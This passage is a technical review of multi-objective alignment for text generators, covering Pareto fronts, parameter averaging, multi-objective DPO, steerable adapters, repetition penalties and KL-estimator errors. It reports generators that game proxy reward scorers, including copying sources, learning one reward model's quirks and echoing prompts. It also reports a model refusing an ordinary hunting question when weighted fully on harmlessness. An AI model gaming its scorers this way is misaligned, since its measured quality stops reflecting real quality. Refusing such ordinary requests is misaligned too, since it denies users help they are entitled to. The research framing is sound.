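One generator dominates another if it scores at least as high on every criterion and higher on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of generators that no other available generator dominates. Suppose a developer has trained three, with these invented average scores:

| Generator | Creativity | Non-toxicity | Sum, creativity weight 0.3 | Sum, creativity weight 0.5 | Sum, creativity weight 0.7 |
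|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| Balanced | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Daring | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.72 |

All three generators are on the Pareto front, because each gain in creativity comes with a loss in non-toxicity. A fourth generator that scored 0.4 and 0.5 would not be on it, because the balanced one beats it on both criteria.

The last three columns give the weighted sums when the two weights add up to 1. The safe generator has the highest sum when creativity has a weight below 0.5, and the daring one does above that. The balanced generator never has the highest sum, although some users might like it best. On a graph of the two scores, all points with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line. Maximising the sum moves that line outwards to the last point where it still touches the front. The balanced generator sits in a dent between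 the other two, so the line always passes it before reaching that point. If its non-toxicity were 0.75 instead of 0.6, the front would bulge outwards, and the balanced generator would have the highest sum at creativity weights between about 0.45 and 0.53.

*ParetoHqD* (2025) uses this geometry to argue that weighted sums are unsuitable for the full range of user preferences, because they can select only the two ends of an inward-bending front. Other rules can select a generator between the ends. For example, if each generator is judged by its lower score, the three score 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, so the balanced one ranks first.

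The dent matters less for average scores than it appears to on the graph. A developer could answer half of all requests with the safe generator and half with the daring one. The averages would be 0.55 and 0.65, better than the balanced generator on both criteria. But half the poems would be bland and the other half offensive, so a user who wants every poem to be moderately creative and mostly inoffensive would still need the balanced generator. It is also unclear how often real fronts bend inwards. In a test on reducing bias in neural networks, *Metanetworks as Regulatory Operators* (2025) found that a method able to reach such dents produced much the same front as a weighted sum.

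### Averaging separately trained generators

The obvious way to obtain a front is to train one generator for every weighting, which soon becomes too expensive. Rewarded soups need only one training run per criterion. The developer starts from a single pre-trained model, makes a copy for each reward and trains each copy on its own reward alone. The copies' parameters are then averaged in the proportions the user wants:

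$$\theta(\lambda)=\sum_k \lambda_k\,\theta_k,\qquad \lambda_k\ge 0,\quad \sum_k\lambda_k=1$$

Here $\theta_k$ stands for all the parameters of the copy trained on reward $k$, and $\lambda_k$ is that copy's share. If a parameter is 0.40 in the creativity copy and 0.60 in the non-toxicity copy, its merged value is 0.45 for a user who wants three parts creativity to one part non-toxicity. The result is one ordinary network that takes no more compute to run than either copy. The developer can set the shares equal to the user's stated priorities or try several mixtures on sample prompts and keep the best.

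Averaging the parameters of two networks usually produces a network that performs badly. It works here because the copies share a starting point and training changes them only a little. Rame and colleagues assume that the averaged network scores at least as high on each reward as the copies do on average, and their experiments support this. They can prove it approximately only for a simplified case, and the assumption fails for networks trained from scratch.

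The researchers tested the method on LLaMA-7B, an early open model, with one reward for the completeness of summaries and another for factual accuracy. Averaging two training runs produced fronts similar in shape to those from many separate runs with different weightings. The researchers measured the area between each front and an ideal point, so smaller values are better. For news articles the area was 0.367 with averaging and 0.340 with separate runs, and for Reddit posts it was 1.176 and 1.186. In several of their other text experiments, the two reward models both judged whether an answer was adequate and differed mainly in how they were built, so those fronts provide little evidence about conflicts between criteria.

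In later tests, however, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 to be harmless, helpful or humorous and found that a separate training run for each weighting consistently beat averaging (*Rewards-in-Context*).

### Training directly for one weighting

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, kept one model per weighting but made each model cheaper to train. They extended direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a generator on pairs of preferred and rejected texts without any reinforcement learning. DPO relies on the formula for the best possible generator under a KL penalty, rearranged to give the reward in terms of the probabilities. For two texts $y_1$ and $y_2$ written for the same prompt, the constant $Z$ in that formula cancels:

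$$R(y_1)-R(y_2)=\beta\,[\ell(y_1)-\ell(y_2)],\qquad \ell(y)=\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

Suppose people have compared poems for creativity, and a scorer already exists for non-toxicity. With weights $w_c$ and $w_t$, the composite reward is $w_c r_c+w_t r_t$. Solving for the difference in creativity gives

$$r_c(y_1)-r_c(y_2)=\frac{1}{w_c}\Big(\beta\,[\ell(y_1)-\ell(y_2)]-w_t\,[r_t(y_1)-r_t(y_2)]\Big)$$

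Training adjusts the generator until the right-hand side, used in the Bradley–Terry formula, predicts which poem people found more creative. The weight and the last term are the only additions to ordinary DPO. The last term makes the generator take toxicity into account as it learns what people find creative.

Suppose the first poem in a pair has a creativity reward 1 point higher than the second's but a non-toxicity reward 0.4 lower. With both weights at 0.5 and $\beta$ at 0.1, the difference in $\ell$ should be $(0.5-0.2)/0.1$, or 3. Training therefore makes the first poem about 20 times as likely, relative to the second, as it was in the reference model. With weights of 0.2 on creativity and 0.8 on non-toxicity, the difference is −1.2, and the second poem's relative likelihood rises by a factor of about 3.3.

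Zhou and colleagues trained seven-billion-parameter models at six weightings of helpfulness and harmlessness. When reward models supplied both the training labels and the test scores, the front was at least as good as the one from reinforcement learning. Each model took 4.0 GPU hours to train, compared with 13.8 for reinforcement learning. They also used the question-answering data of Wu and colleagues to balance overall preference against relevance, factuality or completeness, one at a time. All three fronts were better than those from reinforcement learning, and each model took 9.4 GPU hours instead of 34.0. But the researchers again measured these fronts with the scorers used in training, and people rated none of the outputs.

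### Writing the scores into the prompt

Yang and colleagues train a single generator that takes the desired scores as part of its input. They first score every text in an existing dataset with all the reward models and write the scores into its prompt. The generator then learns by ordinary imitation to produce the text that goes with those scores. Next, they ask it for texts with high scores, rate the results and discard any that fail to reach the top 30% on at least one reward. They train again on the rest, together with similarly filtered texts from the original data.

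The system converts the user's weights into target scores. With $N$ criteria, any criterion with a weight of at least $1/N$ gets the highest score in the training data as its target. For smaller weights, the target falls in proportion to the weight. If a user gives creativity 0.8 and non-toxicity 0.2, the prompt sets the creativity target at the maximum and the non-toxicity target 40% of the way from the lowest score to the highest.

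In Yang and colleagues' tests, this method gave better Pareto fronts than rewarded soups and separate reinforcement-learning runs for harmlessness against helpfulness and for humour against helpfulness. It also did better on summaries, where the criteria were human preference and faithfulness to the source. Some of the gain on summaries may have come from the other two methods starting with a model whose earlier fine-tuning had already made its summaries less faithful.

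### What has held up since

In *Which Preferences to Train On?* (October 2026), Lee, Cho and Park compared several of these methods on Llama 2. Their own method also trains one generator, but it puts the weights themselves in the prompt, as in "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", and uses reinforcement learning on the matching weighted sum. During training, it repeatedly checks which weightings the generator handles worst and trains on those more often. Fixed choices of weightings were unreliable. Training mostly on near-equal weights worked for harmlessness and helpfulness but shrank the front for humour and helpfulness.

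The costs of the methods differ greatly between the two studies:

| Method | Training runs for two criteria | GPU hours, Yang and colleagues | GPU hours, Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate run for each weighting | 5 and 11 respectively | 1,477 | 102 |
| Rewarded soups | 2 | 623 | 19 |
| Target scores in the prompt | 1, in several stages | 54–153 | 20 |
| Weights in the prompt, with reinforcement learning | 1 | not tested | 9 |

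Separate runs use the most compute in both studies. Yang and colleagues reported a large saving over rewarded soups, but it disappeared in the later comparison, so it seems to depend on the training set-up.

Lee and colleagues also rescored the existing answers with reward models that none of the methods had used in training. Their own method stayed ahead on harmlessness and helpfulness, but the Pareto front from Yang and colleagues' method, which uses target scores, collapsed. Lee and colleagues concluded that the target-score generator had learned what earns high scores from particular reward models, not the qualities those scores are meant to measure. This is the most serious evidence against Yang and colleagues' method.

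*Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters* (Karouzos and Aletras, 2026) also mixes parameters. For each criterion, it attaches a small set of extra parameters, called an adapter, to a frozen model. As in rewarded soups, the user's weights set the mixture. But the method trains the adapters together, already mixed, and the same weights determine how much each reward counts in the update, so the mixtures that users later choose have themselves been trained.

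This method covered more of the graph than averaging separately trained adapters did on all four models tested, which had between 4 and 27 billion parameters. This was true both for helpfulness and harmlessness and for solving mathematics problems while following instructions. With the nine-billion-parameter model, moving the balance from one end to the other changed average helpfulness by 1.93 points, compared with 0.30 for a generator trained to read the weights from its prompt. A system that switches between separately trained adapters did better than this method on one of the four models.

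The two 2026 studies do not compare their methods, so it is unclear whether mixed adapters would beat Lee and colleagues' version of weights in the prompt. Both found that plain averaging is no longer the best option, though it remains a simple way to combine generators that a developer already has. Neither tested multi-objective DPO. Its derivation still holds, but it needs a new model for every weighting, a growing disadvantage now that one run can cover them all. Stating the weights in the prompt works poorly if the model has not been trained to follow them. Lee and colleagues found that such a model's scores covered only a fifth to a quarter of the range of a trained model's, and *MATO* (2026) also found limited control when it balanced helpfulness against humour in this way.

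### When a better front means worse text

All these fronts are plotted from proxy rewards, so a generator can reach the outer edge by exploiting a scorer. Among the invented poems about the winter sea, the one that repeats a single line scores highest for both consistency and form, so it would be the only poem on a front drawn for those two criteria.

When Zhou and colleagues put most of the weight on factuality or completeness, some models copied passages from the source, which avoids errors and omissions without answering the question well. In Lee and colleagues' study, a user asked which animals they could hunt for fun. With all the weight on helpfulness, the model listed deer, ducks and other game. With equal weights, it also advised checking local laws and licences. With all the weight on harmlessness, it refused to answer. The refusal may score as the least harmful answer, but few users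 would want a generator weighted that way.

Rame and colleagues acknowledge that generators can exploit proxy rewards, but argue that averaging can reduce the damage because a copy trained on one faulty reward contributes only part of the final network. In an image-captioning test, averaged networks also outperformed the two original copies on measures that neither copy was trained on. Lee and colleagues' test with unfamiliar reward models is a stronger reply, because it showed that one front held up under a new scorer and another did not. However, the new scorers were also models and may share faults with the old ones. None of these studies had people read texts from along the front to check whether the higher-scoring ones were better.

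A measured front can also make a conflict look larger than it is, because it includes only the generators that a particular training method produced. A better method may improve both scores at once. Karouzos and Aletras trained ten nine-billion-parameter models at fixed weightings of helpfulness and harmlessness, and their mixed adapters at equal weights beat all ten on both criteria. A developer who had only the ten models might have concluded that more helpfulness required less harmlessness. In Lee and colleagues' summarisation test, the scores for brevity and faithfulness were almost independent, so there was little trade-off for users to control.

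### Who chooses the weights

A steerable generator still needs someone to choose the weights. If the weights sum to 1 and change in steps of 0.1, two criteria give 11 possible settings, which a user can compare, but five criteria give 1,001. Few users could say whether they want a weight of 30% or 40% on creativity, and the developer would still choose the default, which most users never change. The developer also decides which criteria users can adjust.

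The usual reply is that people can choose after seeing examples, which is easier than setting weights in advance. *Few-shot Steerable Alignment* (2024) infers the balance from a small set of texts that the user has preferred or rejected, and adjusts the generator to match. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) also aims to approximate the front without asking users for weights. These methods make the choice easier, but they carry over any mistaken or passing preference in the examples. Rame and colleagues warn that personalised models could reinforce users' biases and narrow the information they see.

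Increasing the weight on a criterion also has to improve the output on that criterion. In Karouzos and Aletras's test with the nine-billion-parameter model, the generator that read weights from its prompt became less helpful at three of the ten steps that increased the weight on helpfulness. With their own method, this happened at one of the ten steps.

### A toxicity setting turned the wrong way

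A generator that lets users set the level of toxicity also lets them raise it. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that malicious users could request harmful scores, a problem they say affects every method that takes such conditions as input. They recommend additional checks and filters.

Their method is especially vulnerable because its training data includes low-scoring texts labelled with their scores, so the generator learns what to write when a prompt specifies a low harmlessness score. Converting weights to targets makes this worse, because a weight of zero becomes a request for the lowest score in the data. A horror writer who sets non-toxicity to zero because it doesn't matter to them would be requesting the most toxic text the generator can produce.

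Rewarded soups have no such instruction. If the non-toxicity copy's share is zero, the user gets the creativity copy, which was not trained to seek out toxic language, although it may have drifted towards it if the creativity scorer gives shocking text higher scores. Rame and colleagues suggest limiting personalisation to bounds set by copies that the developer has inspected. This works only while the developer controls the mixing, because anyone with the parameters of both copies could try a negative share for non-toxicity.

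Paunova (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Multi-Objective Alignment Techniques for Large Language Models*, recommends making safety a fixed requirement and leaving only the other criteria adjustable. A poem generator would then have a minimum non-toxicity score at every setting, and users could still balance creativity, form and the other criteria. This is the most convincing reply to the danger of misuse, but it gives up part of the original view, because every user has the same limit on toxicity. If the minimum is high, the horror magazine loses the villain's threats as well as the gratuitous slurs. Paunova notes that strict limits can also make models refuse acceptable requests.

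## Do repetition penalties help or harm multi-criteria training?

The invented poem that repeats one line about the winter sea ranks first partly because none of the five scores drops for repetition. Developers penalise repetition at two points. A repetition penalty at sampling lowers the probability of tokens already used while the generator is writing. A repetition term in the reward lowers the score of finished texts that repeat themselves, and training then makes such texts rarer. Software and papers often use the same name for both, but only the reward term changes the generator itself.

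There is fairly good evidence for including a repetition penalty in the reward when the penalty is light and another reward term rewards padding. Applying a repetition penalty during sampling is much harder to defend in training, because it can turn the KL penalty into a reward.

### How the sampling penalty works

The rule that most software still uses comes from Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, who published it with a language model of 1.63 billion parameters. A generator gives every token a score before converting the scores into probabilities. The rule divides the score of any token it has already generated by a constant $\theta$:

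$$p_i=\frac{\exp\big(x_i/(T\,I_i)\big)}{\sum_j\exp\big(x_j/(T\,I_j)\big)},\qquad I_i=\begin{cases}\theta & \text{if token } i \text{ has already appeared}\\ 1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $x_i$ is the token's score and $T$ is the temperature, which controls how strongly the generator favours high scores. Keskar and colleagues wanted the model to pick the most probable token almost every time, because random choices sometimes give a wrong answer, such as Melbourne for the capital of Australia. But always picking the most probable token tends to make the text repeat itself. They found that a $\theta$ of about 1.2 gave a good balance between avoiding wrong answers and avoiding repetition. They did not use the penalty during training.

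Dividing a negative score makes a repeated word more likely, since −6 becomes −5. A contributor to Hugging Face's software reported this in 2019 and fixed it by multiplying negative scores by $\theta$ instead. Hollows (2026), in *Gauge dependence and structured-output corruption in sign-branched repetition penalties*, shows that the fix left another problem. Adding the same constant to every score leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the zero point of a model's scores is arbitrary, yet the penalty depends on it. An invented example with $\theta$ at 1.2 and $T$ at 1 shows how much:

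| Constant added to both scores | Score of repeated word | Score of new word | Odds of the repeated word before the penalty | Odds after the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5.6 | 0.4 | −0.4 | 2.2 to 1 | 2.1 to 1 |
| 0 | 6.0 | 5.2 | 2.2 to 1 | 0.8 to 1 |
| +10 | 16.0 | 15.2 | 2.2 to 1 | 0.15 to 1 |

The same setting has almost no effect in the top row but nearly rules out the repeated word in the bottom row. Hollows ran five models twice with $\theta$ at 1.3, once with 5 added to every score and once with 5 subtracted. The two runs differed in 58% to 96% of their tokens, but were identical without the penalty. A value of $\theta$ that works for one model is therefore a poor guide to another. Penalties that subtract a fixed amount from the score, which many hosted services offer, do not have this problem.

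Developers also need the sampling penalty less than they used to. According to *LZ Penalty* (2025), recent frontier chat models largely do without one, even when they always pick the most probable token. The penalty is still common in software for smaller open models. Ollama, a program for running models locally, applies a $\theta$ of 1.1 by default.

### Why reward training can increase repetition

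Better training has reduced repetition overall, but the reinforcement-learning stage can bring some of it back. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on the Quality and Detectability*, Xu and Zubiaga (2025) compared versions of a seven-billion-parameter Llama model on question answering and instruction following. Training on human preferences improved the answers but made them longer, more repetitive and less varied in syntax and meaning.

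Length is probably one cause of repetition. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) found that PPO greatly lengthened outputs in every setting it tested. If a reward model scores longer answers higher, the generator is trained to write more, and restating a sentence is easier than finding another relevant one. The other scores may not discourage this, since a contradiction check does not penalise repetition and an embedding-based relevance score may hardly change.

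Training also tends to concentrate probability on fewer continuations, which makes ordinary sampling behave more like greedy decoding, where the most probable token is always picked. Greedy decoding led Keskar and colleagues to invent their penalty, so this concentration could be a further cause, though none of these studies isolates it.

*HyperCLOVA X Technical Report* (2024) describes a large Korean and English model that favoured longer outputs after reinforcement learning. Some of these outputs were repetitive, despite a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.04. The developers combined PPO with unlikelihood training, which directly lowers the probability of tokens in repeated sequences. They report that this reduced repetition with little extra computation, but give no figures.

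### A reward built from length, repetition and relevance

The most informative experiment on a repetition term in the reward is by Kim and Seo (2024), in *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment*. To find out which simple, interpretable features could stand in for a learned reward model, they trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on hand-written proxy rewards, adding one feature at a time. They used a separate 34-billion-parameter reward model as the gold reward.

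The length reward is the number of words divided by 100. The repetition term is the number of different trigrams (sequences of three words) divided by the total number of trigrams, so it is 1 when no trigram recurs. The relevance reward measures how similar the embeddings of the question and the answer are. Kim and Seo multiplied these features together:

$$R=\frac{W}{100}\times\frac{U}{N}\times\text{relevance}$$

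Here $W$ is the number of words, $U$ the number of distinct trigrams and $N$ the total number of trigrams. A text of $W$ words has $W-2$ trigrams, so in a long text $W$ and $N$ almost cancel, and the product of length and repetition is close to $U/100$. The generator is therefore rewarded for each new trigram and gets almost nothing for repeating itself.

When the rewards for length and lack of repetition are added, enough length can make up for repetition. For example, the six-word line "The grey sea sleeps under snow" earns 0.06 for length and 1 for lack of repetition, a total of 1.06. Written 20 times, it earns 1.2 for length and 0.05 for lack of repetition, a total of 1.25. Multiplying the two rewards instead gives about 0.06 in both cases, so repeating the line brings no gain.

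Their fourth feature handles questions with a definite answer. GPT-4 sorted the questions in advance into open-ended ones, such as how to make a good first impression, and closed-ended ones, such as how many films a series has. The reward for open-ended questions was still the product above. For closed-ended questions, the reward dropped length and used similarity to a reference answer, multiplied by the repetition term.

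Kim and Seo trained each version with PPO and a KL penalty for up to 5,000 steps, on prompts from two collections, Anthropic-HH and AlpacaFarm. Every 500 steps, they scored the generator's answers to 805 test prompts with both the proxy and the gold reward. They calculated the Spearman correlation between the two, which is 1 if the gold reward always rises when the proxy does and −1 if it always falls when the proxy rises. In the last three columns below, the generators were trained on Anthropic-HH and GPT-4 judged which sentences were relevant.

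| Proxy reward | Correlation, Anthropic-HH | Correlation, AlpacaFarm | Repetition of four-word sequences | Relevant sentences | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | – | 0.05 | 85.9% | 126 |
| Length | −0.66 | −0.58 | 0.32 | 76.5% | 351 |
| Length and repetition | 0.05 | 0.63 | 0.17 | 81.6% | 285 |
| Length, repetition and relevance | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.13 | 84.8% | 305 |
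| All of these, adjusted for question type | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.09 | 85.1% | 243 |

When the proxy reward was length alone, the gold reward rose for the first 1,000 to 1,500 steps and then fell while the proxy kept rising, which is over-optimisation. Adding a repetition penalty made the decline much smaller but did not prevent it. The penalty almost halved repetition and raised the share of relevant sentences by about five percentage points, although it does not measure relevance. On AlpacaFarm, relevance rose more, from 64.5% to 81.3%, and the win rate against an older OpenAI model rose from 24.1% to 41.6%. A repetition penalty can therefore improve another criterion when the generator has been padding its output.

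The correlation became reliably high only with the relevance reward. Once repetition no longer raises the reward, the easiest way to add new trigrams is to drift off topic, which the relevance reward discourages. The relevance reward also reduced repetition a little further. The correlations come from only about ten measurements per run, so the increase from 0.86 to 0.99 is less certain than the overall trend. With ten measurements, swapping two neighbouring ranks in an otherwise perfect ordering gives 0.99.

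The reward combining length, repetition and relevance still damaged the form of answers until Kim and Seo adjusted it for question type. Asked for three antonyms, the generator trained on the unadjusted reward produced a long list. On a test of following instructions, the starting model scored 34.9. Generators trained on AlpacaFarm scored 7.4 with length alone, 13.1 with the repetition term added and 22.6 with relevance as well, and only the version adjusted for question type returned to 34.9. A poem generator would probably have the same difficulty with a request for a haiku, because a reward that increases with every new trigram favours longer poems.

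Kim and Seo also tried adding the features in their final reward instead of multiplying them. Answers grew from 165 to 199 tokens, repetition rose from 0.08 to 0.11, and the instruction-following score fell from 34.9 to 31.4. These differences are modest, but they are consistent with the example of the repeated line.

This is good evidence that a repetition term offsets a reward for length. It is weaker evidence that every composite reward needs a repetition term, because every version with the term also rewarded length on open-ended questions. Training on four learned reward models, with no explicit reward for length, raised repetition only from 0.05 to between 0.08 and 0.11. Kim and Seo did not test the full reward without the repetition term, and they acknowledge that their gold reward is an imperfect model. They tested general helpfulness, so their results are not direct evidence about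 creative writing.

### Opposite results in mathematics

Li, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *MiroMind-M1*, used a repetition term for a different purpose. They trained models to solve mathematics problems and left out the KL penalty so the models could develop long chains of reasoning. Such training can collapse suddenly when the outputs become too alike. To restrain it without the KL penalty, they subtracted a repetition score from the correctness reward, then calculated the advantage as GRPO does.

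The repetition score, $f_i$, is the share of the output that lies inside a repeating loop. If a 1,000-token solution enters a loop after 600 tokens and never leaves it, $f_i$ is 0.4. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. Subtracting $f_i$ gives this solution 0.6 if it is correct and −0.4 if it is wrong. Since $f_i$ cannot exceed 1, a correct answer never scores below a wrong one.

Li, Xiao and colleagues compared training runs of their seven-billion-parameter model with and without a repetition penalty. Accuracy on two AIME competitions was steadier during training with the penalty. They show this in a pair of training curves but give no numerical measure of stability, so the size of the effect is unclear. The runs also had a reliable main reward, which creative writing lacks. Still, the comparison suggests that a repetition penalty can serve part of the KL penalty's purpose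 by preventing one kind of collapse while leaving the generator free to change in other ways.

A similar idea worked less well in *HAPO* (2025), which already trained models to solve problems concisely. Adding a penalty for repeated trigrams made the answers even shorter, but accuracy fell by a further 5%, 8% and 9% or so on three mathematics tests. The penalty was the share of tokens inside repeated trigrams, with a weight of 1, so a correct solution with half its tokens in repeated trigrams lost 0.5, half its reward for being correct. The researchers suspected that the penalty was too strong and suggested looking for longer repeated sequences or reducing the weight.

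Differences between the two projects could explain the results. A solution has to restate expressions as it transforms them, and a trigram count penalises this repetition, while a loop detector mostly should not. *HAPO* also started from a reward for brevity, so its models had little padding to remove, whereas Kim and Seo's experiment rewarded length and produced plenty of it. No study has varied these conditions one at a time, but a repetition term seems most useful when training encourages the generator to pad its text or when the generator tends to get stuck in loops.

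### How a sampling penalty can reverse the KL penalty

A sampling penalty causes a different problem if developers use it while generating texts for training. Many training programs estimate the KL divergence from the sampled tokens, by averaging the logarithm of generator probability over reference probability. This is right on average only if the tokens come from the generator's own distribution, $\pi$. With a sampling penalty they come from an altered distribution, $\mu$, and the average becomes

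$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\!\left[\ln\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\right]=\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\!\left[\ln\frac{\mu}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\right]-\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\!\left[\ln\frac{\mu}{\pi}\right]=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\mu\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\mu\,\|\,\pi)$$

The first step holds because $\ln\mu$ cancels when the second average is subtracted. Without a sampling penalty, $\mu$ equals $\pi$, so the last term is zero and the estimate is correct. With a penalty, the estimate is negative whenever $\mu$ is closer to the reference model than to the generator. The training objective subtracts $\beta$ times this estimate, so a negative estimate adds to the reward.

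Suppose the generator can choose only between a repeated word and a new one. The reference model already favours the repeated word, and the generator has come to favour it more. The sampling penalty divides the repeated word's odds by 9:

| | Repeated word | New word |
|---|---|---|
| Probability under the reference model | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Probability under the generator | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Probability after the sampling penalty | 0.5 | 0.5 |
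| Logarithm of generator over reference model | +0.118 | −0.693 |

The true KL divergence weights the last row by the generator's own probabilities, which gives 0.9 × 0.118 − 0.1 × 0.693, or +0.037 nats. The training program weights it by how often each word appears in the sampled text, which gives 0.5 × 0.118 − 0.5 × 0.693, or −0.288 nats. A generator identical to the reference model would get an estimate of zero, so the objective rewards becoming more repetitive by 0.288 nats per choice when it should penalise it by 0.037. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a text with 50 such choices would gain 1.44 points, more than a perfect score on any one of the five criteria.

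Hugging Face's *Training FAQ*, a guide to its reinforcement-learning software, documents the same effect for two other sampling settings. One is top-k sampling, which allows only the $k$ most probable tokens. The generator can spread its probability so widely that each permitted token is less likely than under the reference model, and the sampler still picks from those tokens. The other is a minimum length, which prevents the text from ending early. By the formula above, a generator gains here by giving the end of the text a high probability. The sampler must then choose other tokens, all of which have become less likely. (The guide describes the generator as lowering the probability of ending, which would make the estimate positive.)

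Hugging Face's guide warns that exploiting such an error can be much easier than learning what the reward is meant to teach. It recommends sampling from the generator's full distribution, with no top-k limit and no minimum length, but does not discuss repetition penalties. Applying the warning to them is an inference from the formula, and no published experiment appears to have tested it.

Whether training would follow the incentive depends on how the program uses the estimate. PPO normally subtracts each token's own log-ratio from its reward. In the example, the new word then gains $0.69\beta$ and the repeated word loses $0.12\beta$, so the update for that choice correctly favours the new word. But PPO also credits earlier tokens with later rewards. Phrases leading up to a word that the generator would probably repeat without the penalty therefore receive some of the average reward of $0.288\beta$,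 which encourages the generator to write more of them.

The error is more direct if a program minimises the average log-ratio as part of the loss. This lowers the probability of tokens that the sampler picks more often than the generator would. Under a sampling penalty, new words are among these tokens, since the sampler picks the new word half the time and the generator would pick it a tenth of the time. Each update therefore raises the probability of the repeated word.

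GRPO usually avoids negative values because, as Li, Xiao and colleagues note, it uses a different estimator, known as K3. For each token K3 computes

$$\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}{\pi}-1-\ln\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}{\pi}$$

which is never below zero. In the two-word example its average is 0.157, about four times the true value. GRPO would therefore not pay for repetition, but it would pull the generator back towards the reference model more strongly than the developer intended.

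Developers can correct the simple estimate by weighting each token by $\pi/\mu$. The weights are 1.8 for the repeated word and 0.2 for the new one, which brings the estimate back to 0.037. Over a whole text, however, the weights multiply and can become extreme. Sampling without the penalty is simpler, and it means the scores reflect what the generator would write on its own. If a penalty removes most repetition before scoring, training has little chance to teach the generator to avoid it, and the repetition may return when someone uses the generator without the penalty.

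### Text that has to repeat

Even a repetition penalty that works as designed can penalise repetition that a text needs. A villanelle has 19 lines, two of which appear four times each. If every line has eight words, the poem contains 150 trigrams, at least 36 of which are repeats, so its unique-trigram ratio is about 0.76. In a product like Kim and Seo's, a perfect villanelle would lose about 24% of its reward because of the repetition its form requires. A sestina also requires repetition, since its lines end in the same six words, and a story that uses a character's three-word name 20 times repeats the same trigram.

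The loss is much smaller if a repetition term with a small weight is added to the other scores. Suppose the unique-trigram ratio is 1.0 for the cliché about the winter sea and 0.3 for the repeated line. With a weight of 0.1, the cliché's total rises from 3.9 to 4.0 and the repeated line's from 3.95 to 3.98, so the cliché now ranks first. The villanelle would lose only 0.024 points at that weight, instead of 0.24 at a weight of 1. Multiplication worked better for Kim and Seo's chat answers, but a small additive term looks safer for verse. A developer could also switch the term off when the prompt asks for a refrain, much as Kim and Seo switched off the length reward for closed-ended questions.

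The sampling penalty is harder to adapt because it acts on single tokens. It applies to a character's name, to commas and to the line break that a poem needs after every line. It can also interfere with rhyme when the generator writes a shared ending as a separate token. Hollows gives a condition for when the penalty displaces the best token. If that token has a positive score $z$ and has already appeared, while the runner-up has not, the runner-up replaces it when the gap between their scores is less than

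$$z\left(1-\frac1\theta\right)$$

A $\theta$ of 1.3 lowers a score of 20 by about 4.6. The penalty can therefore displace a word that was up to 100 times as probable as the alternative. With $\theta$ at 1.1, the limit is about six times. A character called Marta could become Maria halfway through a story, and the generator would then be more likely to keep changing her name.

No one has measured this on verse, but Hollows measured it on JSON, a data format that requires the same brackets, commas and quotation marks throughout. A seven-billion-parameter coding model produced valid output for 97% of 200 specifications without the penalty, 95.5% with $\theta$ at 1.1 and 23% at 1.3. At 1.1, the share of programming problems it solved also fell, from 59% to 47%. In llama.cpp, another program for running models, 12% of the JSON output was valid at 1.3 when the penalty covered only the latest 64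 tokens, compared with 29% when it covered the whole text. The format often required the model to reuse those recent tokens.

Hollows tested the penalty only on finished models, but its results still matter for multi-criteria training. If a developer sampled with the penalty during training, the form scorer would rate texts that the penalty had damaged. The resulting low scores would penalise the generator for errors it might not have made itself.

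A judge model can distinguish some useful repetition from padding. Baldo and colleagues' method penalised both unwanted refrains and changing names in short stories. A penalty based on trigram counts would also discourage the refrains, but it would slightly encourage the changing names.

### Penalties that outweigh the reward

In *RLNVR*, Krishnan and Evans (2025) describe what can happen when developers keep adding penalties. They trained a small model (half a billion parameters) to write social media posts about news articles. A post earned a higher reward if it resembled earlier posts with many likes, replies and reposts. After about 100 steps of the first long run, the eight posts the model wrote for each article were identical and contained little more than the title and a link.

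Identical posts get identical rewards, so the advantages are zero and training can't steer the generator towards better posts. Krishnan and Evans added a penalty for similarity between posts. The generator then began repeating phrases within each post, so they penalised that too. With several penalties in place, it started to output the instructions from its prompt. They concluded that the penalties had outweighed the reward, making it safer to reproduce familiar text than to try anything original.

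Their explanation is plausible, but the numbers need care. They put typical positive rewards at 0.1 to 0.8 and list five penalties:

| Penalty | Smallest value | Largest value |
|---|---|---|
| Echoing the prompt | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Similarity between posts | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Repetition within a post | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Repeated patterns | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Empty post | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Total | 0.85 | 1.00 |

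Krishnan and Evans give the maximum total as 0.85, but that is the sum of the smallest values. They also say they solved the problem by reducing the maximum from 2.8 to 0.85. The table may show the penalties after the reduction, in which case they do not list the ones that caused the problem. Even 0.85 breaks their own rule that stacked penalties should not exceed half of the typical positive reward, because half would be at most 0.4.

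The cause is uncertain for other reasons too. Krishnan and Evans rewrote the instructions when they reduced the penalties, so either change could have stopped the echoing. They also sampled training texts with a top-k limit, which Hugging Face advises against. The model was tiny, and they report no controlled comparison. The case is a reason for caution about the size of penalties, but it doesn't show how often they backfire. It fits the result in *HAPO*, where a penalty nearly as large as the main reward also did harm.

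### An experiment that would settle the question

None of these studies varies the handling of repetition while training a generator on all five criteria. A useful experiment would take one current open model and a fixed composite reward for the five criteria, then compare adding no repetition term, a light unique-trigram term, or a penalty for loops only. It would train the model on each version of the reward both with and without a repetition penalty at sampling. Running these six combinations from three random seeds each would take 18 runs.

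Half the prompts should ask for writing where repetition is usually a fault, such as short stories and free verse. The other half should ask for writing where repetition belongs, such as villanelles, ballads with refrains and stories in which the same names recur. Without this second half, the experiment could reward a generator for abandoning forms that readers want. Additional runs with a small reward for length would test whether the repetition penalty helps only when the training reward encourages padding.

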